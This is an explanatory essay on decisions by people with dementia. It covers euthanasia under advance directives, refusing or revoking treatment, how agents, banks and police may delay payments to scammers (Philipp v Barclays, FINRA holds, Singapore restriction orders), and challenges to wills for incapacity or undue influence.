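The ruling gave doctors more freedom to follow directives, but many specialists would use that freedom cautiously. *Seeking consensus on dilemmas related to euthanasia in dementia* (de Boer, Coers and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study that put eleven statements to a panel of 30 medical, ethical and legal experts. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer in several rounds and read one another's anonymous arguments in between. They counted 80% agreement as consensus.

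| Statement | All | Medical | Ethical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors should never ignore the patient's current expressions and behaviour | 87% | 100% | 89% | 71% |
| A wish to live must take precedence over the directive | 82% | 100% | 89% | 57% |
| Euthanasia requires some current communication with the patient, even if non-verbal | 59% | 89% | 63% | 25% |
| A directive like "if I have to go into a nursing home, I want euthanasia" is unworkable | 92% | 100% | 89% | 88% |

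Only seven to nine panellists from each profession answered these questions, so one person could shift a profession's result by more than ten percentage points, and the panel included nobody with dementia. Still, the doctors were consistently more cautious than the lawyers. Some lawyers argued that the provision on directives would be an "empty shell" if an inarticulate wish to live could override a directive. The doctors may want a clearer sign from the patient partly because they would have to give the injection.

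The last statement in the table is close to what Mrs. Cornel wanted. Panellists objected that moving into a nursing home is not itself unbearable suffering, and that people often can't predict how they will feel about living there. They also thought such a clause was unfair to relatives, who may exhaust themselves providing care at home to avoid triggering it.

*Euthanasia in advanced dementia* (Coers, Ronde and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with doctors, other staff and relatives about fourteen real requests. Doctors had performed euthanasia in seven of these cases, but only two of those seven patients had clearly lost capacity. One doctor said that if a patient ever answered "not after all", he would need to hear a renewed wish directly from the patient, even if nurses heard it twenty times a day. Another had agreed with the family to stop immediately if the patient resisted. Many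 of the doctors had unusually extensive experience of euthanasia, so their colleagues may be even more hesitant.

Doctors rarely perform euthanasia on the basis of an advance directive. *No (true) right to die* reports that they did so for six people with advanced dementia in 2022, while 282 people with dementia received euthanasia when they could still ask for it.

### Bentley v Maplewood

Margot Bentley, a former nurse, lived in a care home in British Columbia. She had not spoken since 2010 and did not seem to recognise her family. *Dementia, Decision-Making, and the Modern (Adult) Guardianship Paradigm* (Hall, 2015) quotes the statement of wishes that Bentley signed in 1991. She wanted to be allowed to die if she had no reasonable prospect of recovering from extreme disability. She refused "artificial means" and "heroic measures", and specified "no nourishment or liquids". She also asked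 for euthanasia if she could no longer recognise her family. In a second, undated statement, she refused tube feeding but did not mention ordinary food and drink.

Staff fed her by resting a spoon or glass on her lower lip. They gave her the food if she opened her mouth, and if she kept it closed, they tried again a couple of times and then stopped. Her husband and daughter asked the court to make the staff stop feeding her altogether, which would have led to her death.

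Her GP thought she opened her mouth by reflex. A palliative care doctor and a capacity assessor thought she was choosing to eat. The assessor had seen her refuse the last of her dinner and then open her mouth for dessert.

The trial judge ruled against the family in 2014. It was unclear whether Mrs. Bentley had meant to refuse all food or only artificial feeding. Provincial law also treated spoon-feeding as personal care, and an advance directive could govern only health care. She had named her husband and daughter as proxies only for medical decisions. Most importantly, the judge found that she could consent to eating and did so whenever she accepted a spoonful. Her earlier statements therefore made no difference, since adults may change their minds.

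The Court of Appeal for British Columbia (2015) agreed. York University's *Bentley v Maplewood* (2015) explains that the judges had to decide whether feeding Mrs. Bentley was battery, which includes touching a patient without consent. Her consent was a complete defence, and nobody had rebutted the presumption that she had capacity. The judges also would not waive the formal requirements for directives, according to Mondaq's *Caregivers must give effect to patients wishes in the here and now*. She died in November 2016, according to Toujours Vivant-Not Dead Yet's *Bentley Case Summary*.

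Surprisingly, the courts treated her as having capacity, though nothing suggests that she could understand and weigh the reasons for and against staying alive. The finding makes sense only if the decision was whether to eat a particular spoonful of pudding. Capacity is specific to a decision, so a court can settle a case like this by how broadly it describes the decision. The Dutch courts asked whether Mrs. Cornel could decide about euthanasia, and she plainly could not.

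Hall suggests a better justification. When someone shows with her body what she wants done to it, carers should respect that in matters of personal care, whether or not she has reasoned about it. This resembles Shiffrin's argument for letting people control their own experiences. Nobody has to pretend that Mrs. Bentley had reconsidered her views on death, but the justification does depend on her really choosing, and there was little evidence that she was.

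### Rules about objecting and revoking

*Dilemmas in Implementing Advance Directives of Patients with Advanced Dementia* (Cantor, Choi and Young, 2025) includes a summary of American law by Norman Cantor, a legal scholar. He writes that a patient can revoke a directive without formality, but must have some capacity to weigh the treatment against the values behind the directive. He cites a 2024 Oklahoma ruling that revocation should ordinarily require clear and convincing proof.

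The Uniform Rights of the Terminally Ill Act (1989), a model for state laws, let people revoke a living will at any time, whatever their mental condition. Under such a rule, a confused patient can cancel the refusal in her living will by saying that she wants treatment. But the revocation may not lead to treatment, because if her daughter then has to decide by substituted judgment, she may rely on the same values that led her mother to write the directive.

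Under New York's health care proxy law, a patient's objection to her agent's decision prevails unless a court finds that she lacks capacity, even if her doctors have already concluded that she does. The rule applies whether she is demanding treatment or refusing it. It mainly determines who has to go to court and what happens in the meantime, but that can decide the outcome, since a patient with untreated pneumonia may die before a judge hears the case.

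German law distinguishes a free will from a *natural will*, which is what someone wants when illness prevents her from deciding freely. Doctors can sometimes treat a patient against her natural will, but this is compulsion. They must first try to persuade her and look for a less burdensome alternative. The treatment must avert serious harm and be consistent with her earlier wishes, and a court must approve it. German lawyers disagree about whether a natural will to live can revoke an earlier refusal of treatment.

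The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to respect a person's "rights, will and preferences" in matters of legal capacity. De Boer and colleagues describe it as favouring helping people make their own decisions over letting others decide for them. But the phrase leaves open what to do when someone's will and preferences diverge.

The psychiatrist George Szmukler suggests that a person's preference is what she wants at the moment, while her will is her deeply held and fairly stable values. When they conflict, he gives priority to her will. This works well for Daniel, the man with bipolar disorder, who prefers to refuse medication while manic but has a settled will to take it. It is less helpful when someone with dementia has enjoyed her life for two years, because she may have developed a new will or may just have had the same preference for a long time.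 Dworkin and Jaworska would disagree about which, and the convention's wording cannot settle it.

### Two verdicts on Lee

Cantor and his co-author William Choi take opposite sides on an invented patient. When Lee, a retired newspaper editor, learned that she had early dementia, she signed a directive refusing all life-saving treatment once she could no longer read and understand a newspaper. Five years later she can't read or recognise her daughter, but she enjoys music and television. She has pneumonia, which antibiotic pills could cure. She says "I want to keep living", though she doesn't understand what pneumonia is. Her daughter asks the doctors to follow the directive.

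Cantor would withhold the antibiotic because Lee wanted to avoid a condition she considered undignified, whether or not she suffered in it. Her contentment therefore does not remove her reason for refusing. He also argues that doctors should not give a patient's unconsidered words more authority just because she is asking to live. If a patient with no directive said "I would rather die", doctors would still treat her if they thought it best for her.

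The argument shows that Lee's words are not a competent decision, but not that the directive should prevail. In Cantor's comparison, the doctors override the patient because treatment is good for her. The antibiotic would also be good for Lee as she is now, so the comparison doesn't settle whether her present welfare or her earlier decision matters more.

Choi would give her the pills. He argues that people keep revising their life stories, often without much reflection, and that we should not deny someone this freedom because of a cognitive disability. He also thinks it is worse to let someone die when she wants to live than to break an earlier instruction. Cantor replies that if instinctive remarks can defeat a directive, then a directive stops protecting the faith of a Jehovah's Witness with dementia as soon as he says he wants to live. This is a real problem for Choi's view, and he doesn't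 explain how to avoid it.

The law is less settled than Cantor implies. He cites three rulings that let families refuse life support based on a patient's earlier wishes. Two of the patients were unconscious, and he does not say that the third, who had had a stroke, asked to live. A New York court allowed a malpractice claim against a doctor who gave a life-extending antibiotic to a patient with advanced dementia despite a clear directive. That case is closer to Lee's situation, but Cantor does not mention that patient requesting treatment either.

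### Does the law favour a wish to live?

To some extent, the law gives more weight to a patient's present words when they favor staying alive. The British Columbia courts let Mrs. Bentley's acceptance of food prevail over a written refusal, and most of the Dutch panel would put a wish to live ahead of a directive. De Boer and colleagues note that in practice a patient needs much more capacity to ask for euthanasia than to express a wish to live. German law sometimes allows doctors to treat a patient despite her refusal.

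Mrs. Cornel's case is only a partial exception, because she asked to die far more often than she said "not now". Earle Spring's case is a clearer one, because the court let his family stop his dialysis despite reports that he wanted to live.

Physical resistance also matters, whichever outcome the patient wants. Mrs. Bentley could refuse any spoonful by keeping her mouth shut. German doctors need a court's approval to treat a patient by force, and the Dutch review committee objected strongly to the way Arends continued after Mrs. Cornel rose. Wijsbek and Nys defend a related distinction, that treating someone against her earlier refusal violates her autonomy but declining to kill her does not, because nobody has a right to be killed.

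There is good reason to give a wish to live some extra weight. If Lee's doctor gives her the antibiotic and her contentment turns out to have been a passing mood, he can follow her directive when she next gets pneumonia, but if he withholds it and has misjudged her, he can't correct the mistake. The same argument will apply to every later infection, though, and a doctor who always accepts it will never follow the directive. He and Lee's daughter should therefore agree now on what would change his mind, such as several weeks in which she is mostly distressed or no longer responds to the music.

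## What can an agent do when someone insists on paying a scammer?

A doctor who gives Lee an antibiotic can change course at her next infection, and an agent who delays a payment can also change course later. If Ruth's agent holds back her $38,000, he can send it next week even if the "fraud investigator" proves genuine, but if he wires it to a thief, she will probably never get it back. He therefore has a good reason to wait, but he still needs to know whether the law lets him and how long he can keep refusing while Ruth tells him to pay.

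### Money trouble before a diagnosis

Trouble with money often starts years before a dementia diagnosis. *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias* (Nicholas et al., 2021) linked the credit reports of 81,364 older Americans to their medical claims. Everyone in the sample lived alone, so no spouse could take over the bills. Six years before their diagnosis, people who later developed dementia were slightly more likely to miss payments than similar people who did not (7.7% against 7.3%). Two and a half years before diagnosis, they were also more likely to have a poor credit score. By the quarter after diagnosis, the gap in missed payments had grown to one percentage point.

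*The Financial Consequences of Undiagnosed Memory Disorders* (Gresenz et al., 2024) also matched credit records with Medicare data and found the same pattern. In the year before diagnosis, people were about 34% more likely to be behind on a credit card than before the disease set in, and about 17% more likely to be behind on a mortgage. These figures seem much larger than the first study's because they are relative increases in something fairly uncommon.

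Neither study shows that a late bill is good evidence of dementia. Most people who miss a payment are busy, short of money or disorganised. A change in a person's habits is more informative, such as when a woman who has paid her gas bill on the first of the month for forty years stops opening her bills.

Being easy to deceive may also be an early sign of dementia. In *Scam Awareness Related to Incident Alzheimer Dementia and Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Boyle and colleagues (2019) asked 935 older people without dementia questions such as whether they listen to telemarketers and find it hard to end a call. Over about six years, 151 of them developed Alzheimer's dementia. Higher scores meant less awareness of scams, and each additional point was associated with a rate of dementia about 56% higher. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for cognitive test scores, but it was too weak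 to predict whether any one person would develop dementia.

Falling for a scam does not by itself show that a person is impaired. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of the country's scam victims were under 50. People 65 and over made up 14% of victims but had the highest average loss, at S$42,347. In the United States, ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Plans to Beef Up Fraud Rules* (2026) quotes an official estimate that people over 60 lost more than $4.8 billion to fraud in 2024. The true figure is presumably higher, since many victims never report the fraud.

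The story Ruth heard on the telephone is common. In the version the Singapore police describe, someone posing as a bank or phone company employee passes the victim to a supposed official, who tells them to move their money to a "safety account". Two in five victims of this type of scam are 65 or over, and the average loss is S$66,643.

### Mrs. Philipp's £700,000

The UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) concerned the same kind of scam. In February 2018 a man telephoned Dr Robin Philipp, claiming to work for Britain's financial regulator on a fraud investigation. He persuaded Dr Philipp and his wife, Fiona, that they had to move their savings into "safe accounts". Nobody suggested that either of them lacked capacity.

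A police officer visited Dr Philipp and his wife on 5 March to warn them that she thought someone was defrauding them. The fraudster had already persuaded them not to cooperate with the police, and he could make his calls appear to come from the officer's mobile number. That same day Dr Philipp had £950,000 moved from his investments into his wife's account at Barclays. On 10 March the couple went to a branch, where she sent £400,000 to a company in the United Arab Emirates, and on 13 March they went back and she sent £300,000 to another. The bank telephoned her before each payment, and she confirmed both.

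The police visited again on 15 March, and the couple again said they wanted nothing to do with them. The next day the police warned the bank, which froze the account. Mrs. Philipp then tried to send the remaining £250,000. When the bank refused, she and her husband told its fraud department, falsely, that they would lose a contract if the money didn't go that day. They believed the police only after a third visit on 26 March, three weeks after the first. By then they had lost £700,000, most of their life savings.

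Mrs. Philipp sued Barclays, arguing that a bank must not carry out a customer's instruction while it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is defrauding her. The judges unanimously disagreed. Lord Leggatt's judgment started from the ordinary contract between a bank and its customer. When the bank makes a payment for her, it acts as her agent and has a strict duty to follow her instructions. If she has the money and the instruction is clear, the bank must pay promptly, and it is not the bank's role to judge whether the payment is wise.

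Mrs. Philipp's lawyers relied on earlier cases in which banks did have to stop and ask questions. In those cases, a company director or another representative had used his authority over an account to steal from it. Lord Leggatt explained that nobody who appoints an agent authorises the agent to steal from them, so the customer had never really given the instruction. In one of his examples, Sir Harold Reckitt went abroad and left his solicitor with a power of attorney, which the solicitor used to buy himself a Rolls-Royce. The judges in that case held that the power did not cover this, however widely it was worded. But Mrs. Philipp had given her instructions in person, so there was no doubt that they were hers.

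Mrs. Philipp's lawyers also argued that she had not "really" intended to pay criminals. Lord Leggatt answered that an intention based on a mistaken belief is still real, even if someone else's lie caused the belief. The lie gave her a right to get the money back from the fraudster, but no claim against the bank, which had not deceived her.

Ruth intends to send the money even though, as noted earlier, sending it will defeat her purpose. Whether her instruction or her purpose matters to an agent depends on what he has agreed to do for her. A bank has agreed to carry out payments, quickly and in enormous numbers, for people it mostly doesn't know. The person Ruth chose to manage her money has agreed to look after her interests, and he can't fulfill that duty just by doing what she tells him.

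### When a bank may stop

Lord Leggatt left three openings, one of which is that a bank and its customer can agree to different terms. Barclays's terms allowed it to refuse a payment that it reasonably connected to fraud, so it could lawfully block the last £250,000. But they didn't require it to refuse, and Mrs. Philipp's claim depended on the bank having had a duty to do so.

A bank may also have to question an order when it knows something the customer doesn't. In an Australian case from 1978, a judge compared a bank to a security guard whose employer has told him to hand the week's wages to the paymaster. If the guard learns that the paymaster plans to steal them, it would be unreasonable for him to obey. The judge concluded that a bank should not carry out an order if it knows something that would make the customer withdraw it. Lord Leggatt did not decide whether this was the right test,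 but he thought a bank with reliable information from the police might have to tell the customer and check that she still wants to go ahead. In his view, Mrs. Philipp could not use the test against Barclays because she knew everything the bank knew when it paid, including how large the payments were, where they were going and that she had never dealt with the companies receiving them.

That is a little hasty, because although she knew those facts, a fraud department that has seen hundreds of large first-time payments to foreign companies also knows what such payments usually mean. But someone with that kind of experience had come to her house and told her this, and she had not believed it.

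John Stuart Mill's example in *On Liberty* (1859) runs into the same difficulty. Mill thought that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, anyone may pull him back without infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. Once he knows about the danger, he may decide whether to cross. The example works because the man believes the warning. Mrs. Philipp heard hers and thought it was part of the fraud. An agent can fairly say that she still didn't know about the danger, but if he may overrule anyone who disagrees with him about the facts, she has very little right to decide.

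The third opening is for customers like Ruth. Citing a 2011 Singapore ruling, Lord Leggatt wrote that if a bank has reasonable grounds to believe a customer lacks the mental capacity to manage her account, its duty of care may require it to hold her instructions until it can make further inquiries. So if two customers believed the same scammer, the bank could have a duty to make one customer's payment but hold the other's because she seemed to lack capacity. The distinction makes sense because a person without capacity may not have validly instructed the bank. But it gives less protection to victims who have capacity, and it requires bank staff to notice dementia over the telephone.

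### Ruth's instructions to her own agent

An agent under a durable power of attorney must first determine whether Ruth can make this decision. If she can, the decision is hers. He should tell her everything he knows about the caller, and he can resign rather than make the transfer himself, but he has no power to stop her from making it.

If Ruth has lost capacity for the decision, her instruction does not bind her agent. His first duty under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law for American states, is to follow her reasonable expectations, and what she says today is only evidence of them. Her best-documented expectation is her own rule about strangers, so he would breach his duty if he skipped the call to her daughter because Ruth was shouting at him to hurry.

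If the agent gets in the way, the "investigator" will probably tell Ruth to dismiss the agent. Revoking a power of attorney takes capacity too. In England, the Mental Capacity Act lets someone revoke a lasting power of attorney, the English equivalent, at any time when she has the capacity to do so. The American model act addresses this indirectly, through its rules on court review. If a relative asks a court to review the agent's conduct, the court must dismiss the request if the principal asks, unless it finds that she lacks the capacity to revoke the agent's authority.

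Capacity is specific to a decision, so Ruth could lack the capacity to decide on the wire transfer and still have the capacity to dismiss her agent. She may be unable to keep the evidence about the investigator in mind from one hour to the next, but still understand quite well that she is telling her agent to stop handling her money. Her agent can't ignore a valid revocation just because her reason for it is bad. He could ask a court to set it aside because the investigator obtained it by deceiving her, and while he waits he should make sure her daughter and her bank know what is happening.

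A power of attorney gives the agent access to Ruth's money but does not take away her own access. She can still ring the bank herself, and if the bank does not know she is ill, it may well pay. The agent should therefore tell the bank about her condition beforehand, in writing and with a doctor's letter. In England that would give the bank the grounds for inquiry that Lord Leggatt described. But the bank should not simply take the agent's word for it. Sir Harold Reckitt's solicitor had a power of attorney, and a dishonest agent could steal more easily if the bank stopped listening to the person whose money it was.

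If none of this works, the agent or a relative can ask a court to appoint a guardian or conservator with control of her money. This is the most effective protection, but most people who sign a durable power of attorney hope to avoid it.

### Three kinds of pause

Lord Leggatt said parliaments and regulators, not courts, should decide whether banks must protect customers from their own instructions. Several have now done so, and their rules differ mainly in who may interfere and for how long.

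| | US brokerage hold | UK payment delay | Singapore restriction order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable belief that someone is financially exploiting a customer who is 65 or over, or who has an impairment | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer | Reasonable belief that a person will give money to a scammer, after persuasion has failed |
| Who decides | The brokerage firm | The bank | The police |
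| Longest duration | 55 business days | 72 hours beyond the usual next-day deadline | 180 days |
| How it ends | It expires, or the firm, a state agency or a court ends it sooner | The bank pays or refuses | It expires, or the police cancel it early or on appeal |

The Philipps' case gives a rough idea of how long a pause needs to be. They took 21 days to believe the police, and 16 of those came after Mrs. Philipp gave her first payment instruction. A British delay starting with that instruction would have run out long before she changed her mind. An American hold or a Singapore order could have lasted long enough.

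### American holds and trusted contacts

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes the rules for brokerage firms in the United States. According to FINRA's *Attachment A* (2022), a firm may place a hold under Rule 2165 if it reasonably believes that someone has exploited the customer, is doing so, has tried to, or will try to. Ruth's age alone qualifies her, so the firm doesn't have to assess her capacity, which its staff aren't trained to do.

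The rule permits holds but does not require them. A firm that places one must start an internal review and, within two business days, notify everyone authorised to trade on the account except those it suspects. The first hold lasts up to 15 business days. The firm can add 10 if its review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state agency or a court. JD Supra's *FINRA Amends Rule 2165* (2022) explains that FINRA added the 30-day extension in 2022, when it also extended the rule from withdrawals to trades. Including trades closed a gap, because selling a retirement portfolio at the wrong moment can do lasting damage even if the cash never leaves the account.

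The firm must also try to notify the customer's *trusted contact*, someone she has named in advance for the firm to tell or consult when a request looks harmful. An amendment to Rule 4512 that took effect with the original hold rule in February 2018 requires firms to make reasonable efforts to get a name from each customer, though the customer may decline to give one, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-11* (2017). A trusted contact has no power over the account but can give the firm useful information, such as whether the customer knows the person she is trying to pay.

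The customer chooses the contact while she is well, so the firm is acting on her own earlier wish when it calls. She also gives up very little by naming someone. Ruth's rule about calling her daughter works the same way but goes slightly further, because the call must happen before the money moves. Neither arrangement will help if the person she named is the one taking her money, so it may be wise to name two people who don't live together.

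There is less evidence about whether holds work. FINRA reviewed its rules in 2020 and concluded that they were helpful and effective, but it relied on feedback from firms and other interested parties. Such feedback cannot show how many customers would have lost money without a hold, or how many holds delayed genuine payments.

In August 2026, FINRA asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve a new Rule 2166, which would let a firm delay a transaction for up to 10 business days if it reasonably believed that fraud was involved, whatever the customer's age. FINRA calls this a "speed bump". Its January proposal allowed only five days, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026), which adds that the longest hold for exploited older customers would nearly triple.

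The age-neutral rule would help people like the 45-year-old accountant who got a call about thieves from someone posing as his bank. He needs a few days and a reliable phone number, and the rule would not require anyone to claim he is frail. The much longer holds for older customers are harder to defend. The American Securities Association, which represents financial firms, supported short delays but warned that long ones could turn into freezes lasting months, according to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal*. FINRA would allow the extra time only when the authorities need it, but a healthy 70-year-old who is buying a flat could still lose it while a state agency works through its backlog.

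### British delays and refunds

Since October 2024, British banks that suspect fraud have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours beyond the usual deadline while they contact the customer or the police. They must tell the customer about the delay and cover any interest or charges it causes. Three days may be enough time if the customer will believe her real bank once she speaks to it.

Britain relies more on refunds. Shortly before the Philipp judgment, Parliament passed a law requiring a compulsory refund scheme, which began in October 2024. Banks must normally refund up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning, but not if she was vulnerable in a way that affected her ability to protect herself. A person with dementia who ignored the warning because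 she had forgotten it should therefore still get a refund. The regulator reported that, in the scheme's first months, banks returned well over four-fifths of the money lost in the cases it covered.

A refund has an advantage over a hold because nobody has to overrule the customer. She makes her payment, and if it proves to be a mistake, other people absorb most of the loss. Because the banks pay for the refunds, they also have a strong reason to get better at spotting fraud. But other customers ultimately bear the cost, and the criminal still gets the money. The scheme also doesn't cover payments abroad, so Mrs. Philipp would have got nothing from it.

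### Singapore's restriction orders

In January 2025 Singapore's parliament passed a law for people who still want to pay scammers despite warnings. *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* (Sun, 2025), the minister's speech introducing it, describes two such people. A 64-year-old woman spent two years sending money to a man who said he was working on an oil rig and would marry her when the job was done. She had lost about S$400,000 by the time her family and the police convinced her it was a scam. A 33-year-old man put S$200,000 into an investment recommended by a girlfriend he had met online. Even after banks and the police had spoken to him, he tried to borrow more from his parents.

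In the first nine months of 2024, people who sent the money themselves accounted for 86% of Singapore's scam reports and 94% of the losses. Until a law took effect in July 2025, neither the police nor the banks had legal power to stop these transfers.

In Singapore, a police officer can now order banks to block a person's transfers, cash machine withdrawals and credit. By default the order goes to the seven banks that hold most of the country's consumer accounts. The officer must reasonably believe that the person will give money to a scammer and that the order is necessary to protect them. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) describes the order as a last resort, for when other ways of convincing the person have failed. The police might not need an order if, for instance, the victim agreed to let a trusted brother watch over a joint account.

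Each order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times. They use the time to gather evidence, bring in relatives and keep talking to the person. The person can appeal only to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, and the order stays in force during the appeal. This is a weak safeguard, because the Commissioner is reviewing the judgment of a senior officer in the same force, and the person's main complaint is that the police won't believe him.

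So far the police have used the power sparingly. Sun's ministry expected five to ten orders a month, which would have meant at least 37 by mid-February 2026. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) reports twelve orders. Nine were still in force, the police had lifted one because the person was no longer at risk, and two had run for the full 180 days.

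It is unclear whether twelve orders is a good sign. People may give in more readily when they know that an order is the next step, or officers may be reluctant to ask for one. Sun told parliament that the police were not counting their successful and unsuccessful interventions when the law passed, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Twelve orders can't explain much of the fall in Singapore's scam losses, which dropped by about 18%, or nearly S$90 million, between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The two orders that ran out are more informative, because they suggest that some people will hold on to a false belief even when others patiently contradict it for six months.

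The orders are also hard on the people they protect. Banks said they couldn't let regular bill payments through without major changes to their systems, and the government has decided not to press them for now. Ten of the twelve people had to ask the police for money for daily expenses. The police agreed each time, but it must be humiliating to ask a detective for grocery money, particularly for someone who still believes the scammer is their fiancée.

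Hazel Poa, an opposition politician, supported the law but wanted people to be able to opt out. In *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa* (Poa, 2025), she suggested that they should first have to apply in person, wait 30 days and go through counselling. The government refused. Her proposal deserved more consideration, at least for people who opt out when no scammer is involved. Someone who calmly decides that she would rather risk being cheated than have the police control her account is making the same kind of decision as Daniel, who asked his doctors to overrule him, though she has decided the other way. An opt-out that a victim could use in the middle of a scam would be much less sensible, because the scammer would talk him through the form.

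Another way to stop the money is to block the scammer's account instead of the victim's. In September 2026, Singapore gave police the power to disable accounts they suspect scammers are using, for up to 30 days with one extension (Goh, 2026, *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*). Preventing a scammer from receiving a transfer doesn't violate anyone's autonomy. But scammers have plenty of accounts, and many are in other countries.

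### When the time runs out

If someone still wants to pay the scammer after 180 days, Singapore's police must let him. Sun said the state "cannot handhold the victim indefinitely", and that the responsibility is the victim's from then on. This is a reasonable limit for the 33-year-old man. He has had six months to hear and consider the evidence, and it is his money. An agent acting for a capable adult should accept a similar limit, even if the result is painful to watch.

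A temporary hold would make no sense for Ruth. She may accept on Monday that the investigator is a crook, forget it by Tuesday and be just as frightened when he calls on Wednesday. Another month of explanations will not leave her better informed, and she can't take responsibility for a risk she can't remember. Her agent needs a safeguard that lasts as long as her illness does. The agent needs a hold less than a broker or police officer does, because his authority does not expire after 55 business days.

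The best protections are the ones Ruth could have set up herself. Singapore's banks offer a "Money Lock", which lets customers block digital transfers from part of their savings. It is a small self-binding directive for money that a person can set up while she is well. If Ruth never did this, her agent can get similar protection now by moving most of her savings to an account that needs a second signature. He can leave her a card and enough in her current account for lunches, taxis and the choir.

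He also has to deal with her fear. She has heard that thieves are after her savings, and a flat refusal will only make her more anxious to protect the money, perhaps by going to the bank on her own. He could sit down with her, call the number on the back of her bank card, and let someone at the bank tell her the money is all there. Then they should call her daughter. If the investigator calls again tomorrow, they may have to do it all again.

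## When should a changed gift or will be taken at face value?

Ruth's agent can expose the "fraud investigator" by calling her bank, but he has no such simple way to check whether she should leave her house to her carer. The carer may be kind, and Ruth may love her and know perfectly well that her children will inherit less. In that case nothing has gone wrong, although the children may disagree. Pressure is hard to see from outside, since a carer who was bullying Ruth would also cook her lunch and drive her to the lawyer's office.

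Judges usually hear these cases after the person has died, when nobody can ask her what she meant. English courts have separate rules on whether she had the mental capacity to make a will, whether she knew what was in it, and whether somebody forced her to sign.

### Capacity to make a will

The English test comes from *Banks v Goodfellow*, an 1870 Queen's Bench judgment. John Banks had been in an asylum in 1841, and he still believed that evil spirits and a dead man, Featherstone Alexander, were chasing him. In 1863 he left his property to his niece, Margaret Goodfellow. He was also a careful landlord. While his lawyer was there about the will, Banks worked out the rent on his cottages, offered his rent collector a seven-year lease, and turned down a cheque because there was no bank nearby.

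Some earlier judges had reasoned that the mind is a single thing, so a person with any delusion is of unsound mind and cannot make a will. Chief Justice Sir Alexander Cockburn disagreed. The court let Banks's will stand because his delusions had nothing to do with who should get his cottages.

The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law of England and Wales, summarises the test in the Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025). A *testator*, the person making the will, must be able to understand:

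- that she is making a will, and what it will do;
- the extent of what she owns;
- who has a claim on her estate, such as her children.

She must also have no delusion or mental disorder that impairs her understanding or influences whom she favours. *Test for Capacity to Execute Will* quotes Cockburn as saying that no disorder should "poison his affections".

If Ruth thinks her dead sister lives upstairs, she can still make a will, as Banks could. If she cuts out her son because her illness has convinced her that he steals from her, the will fails. It also fails if she cannot keep in mind that she has children.

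Anyone relying on a will must prove that the testator had capacity, but a judge will presume it if the will looks rational and the testator signed it properly. If a challenger then raises a real doubt, the person relying on the will must prove capacity. Mr Justice Briggs set out these steps in *Key v Key* (2010), which is quoted in a later judgment published by the National Archives. The testator must also have known and approved the will's contents. Judges normally infer this from the signature, but they look more closely in suspicious circumstances, such as when the main beneficiary wrote the will. That beneficiary must then dispel the suspicion.

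### Undue influence in gifts and wills

If Ruth signed her house over to the carer now, English law would make the gift fairly easy to challenge. A challenger could prove *actual* undue influence, such as a threat. They could also rely on *presumed* undue influence, by showing that Ruth trusted and depended on the carer and that the gift was too large for ordinary affection to explain. The carer would then have to show that Ruth had acted freely, perhaps after independent advice. According to the law firm Sinclair Gibson, even honest advice can count as undue influence in a relationship like this. Ruth's $300 a month to the choir would not normally raise the presumption, at least if nobody there has influence over her.

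Pearce explains in *Undue Influence* that there is no such presumption for wills, so the challenger must prove that somebody coerced the testator. In the Court of Appeal's *Rita Rea v Remo Rea & Ors* (2024), Lord Justice Newey took the meaning of coercion from Victorian judges, one of whom told a jury that a testator "may be led but not driven". A daughter may appeal to her mother's affection, gratitude or pity, but she may not threaten her or nag her until her mother gives in for the sake of peace. If a coerced testator could speak freely, she would say "this is not my wish, but I must do it". How much pressure this takes depends on the person, and someone in her last days may agree to anything just to make the other person stop talking.

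The difference between gifts and wills makes some sense. People usually want to leave their property to those closest to them, so a presumption based on closeness would cast suspicion on a great many ordinary wills. A lifetime gift can also leave the giver homeless, whereas a will costs her nothing while she is alive. On the other hand, by the time anyone challenges a will, the person who could best describe the pressure is dead. (Some American states do presume undue influence when someone the testator trusted helped to arrange a will in their own favour, so Ruth's carer might have more to explain there.)

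### Anna Rea's house

Newey's case resembled Ruth's. In 1986 Anna Rea made a will dividing her property equally among her four children. After she had a heart attack in 2009, her daughter Rita moved in and became her main carer. Two of her three sons helped for a while in 2015 but stopped that November. Within days Rita booked an appointment with a solicitor, and on 7 December Anna, who was 85, signed a will leaving her London house to Rita. The sons learned of the will after Anna died the following July.

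The solicitor was careful. She wanted to take instructions from Anna alone, but Anna insisted that Rita stay. She then asked the GP to assess Anna's capacity, and saw Anna without Rita on the day Anna signed. Anna told the GP that Rita had looked after her and had nothing, while her sons had homes and jobs. At the last meeting she changed the draft so that all four children would share whatever was left apart from the house.

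The trial judge accepted that Anna had capacity and understood her will, but he found that Rita had coerced her. He relied on Anna's frailty and dependence, Rita's forceful personality, and the secrecy. He also thought Rita had lied about how the will came about. In his view, neither professional had taken effective steps to rule out pressure, leaving Anna to "self-certify" that she was free of it.

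The Court of Appeal reversed his decision. Newey found that the judge's reasons fitted persuasion, which is lawful, at least as well as coercion. Rita might have lied to hide that she had encouraged her mother. Rita's six years of care also gave Anna an obvious reason to favour her. A challenger has to show that coercion is more probable than any other explanation, and Newey thought judges could often start by assuming it is unlikely.

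Still, Anna may have made her choice without knowing that Rita owned a flat, which left Rita with about £186,000 when she sold it. Newey observed that Anna was more likely to give her daughter the house without any coercion if she thought Rita had nothing. That is true, but it also means Anna may have acted partly on a false belief. She might well have left Rita the house anyway in return for the care, and a solicitor who knew about the flat could have asked her whether she would.

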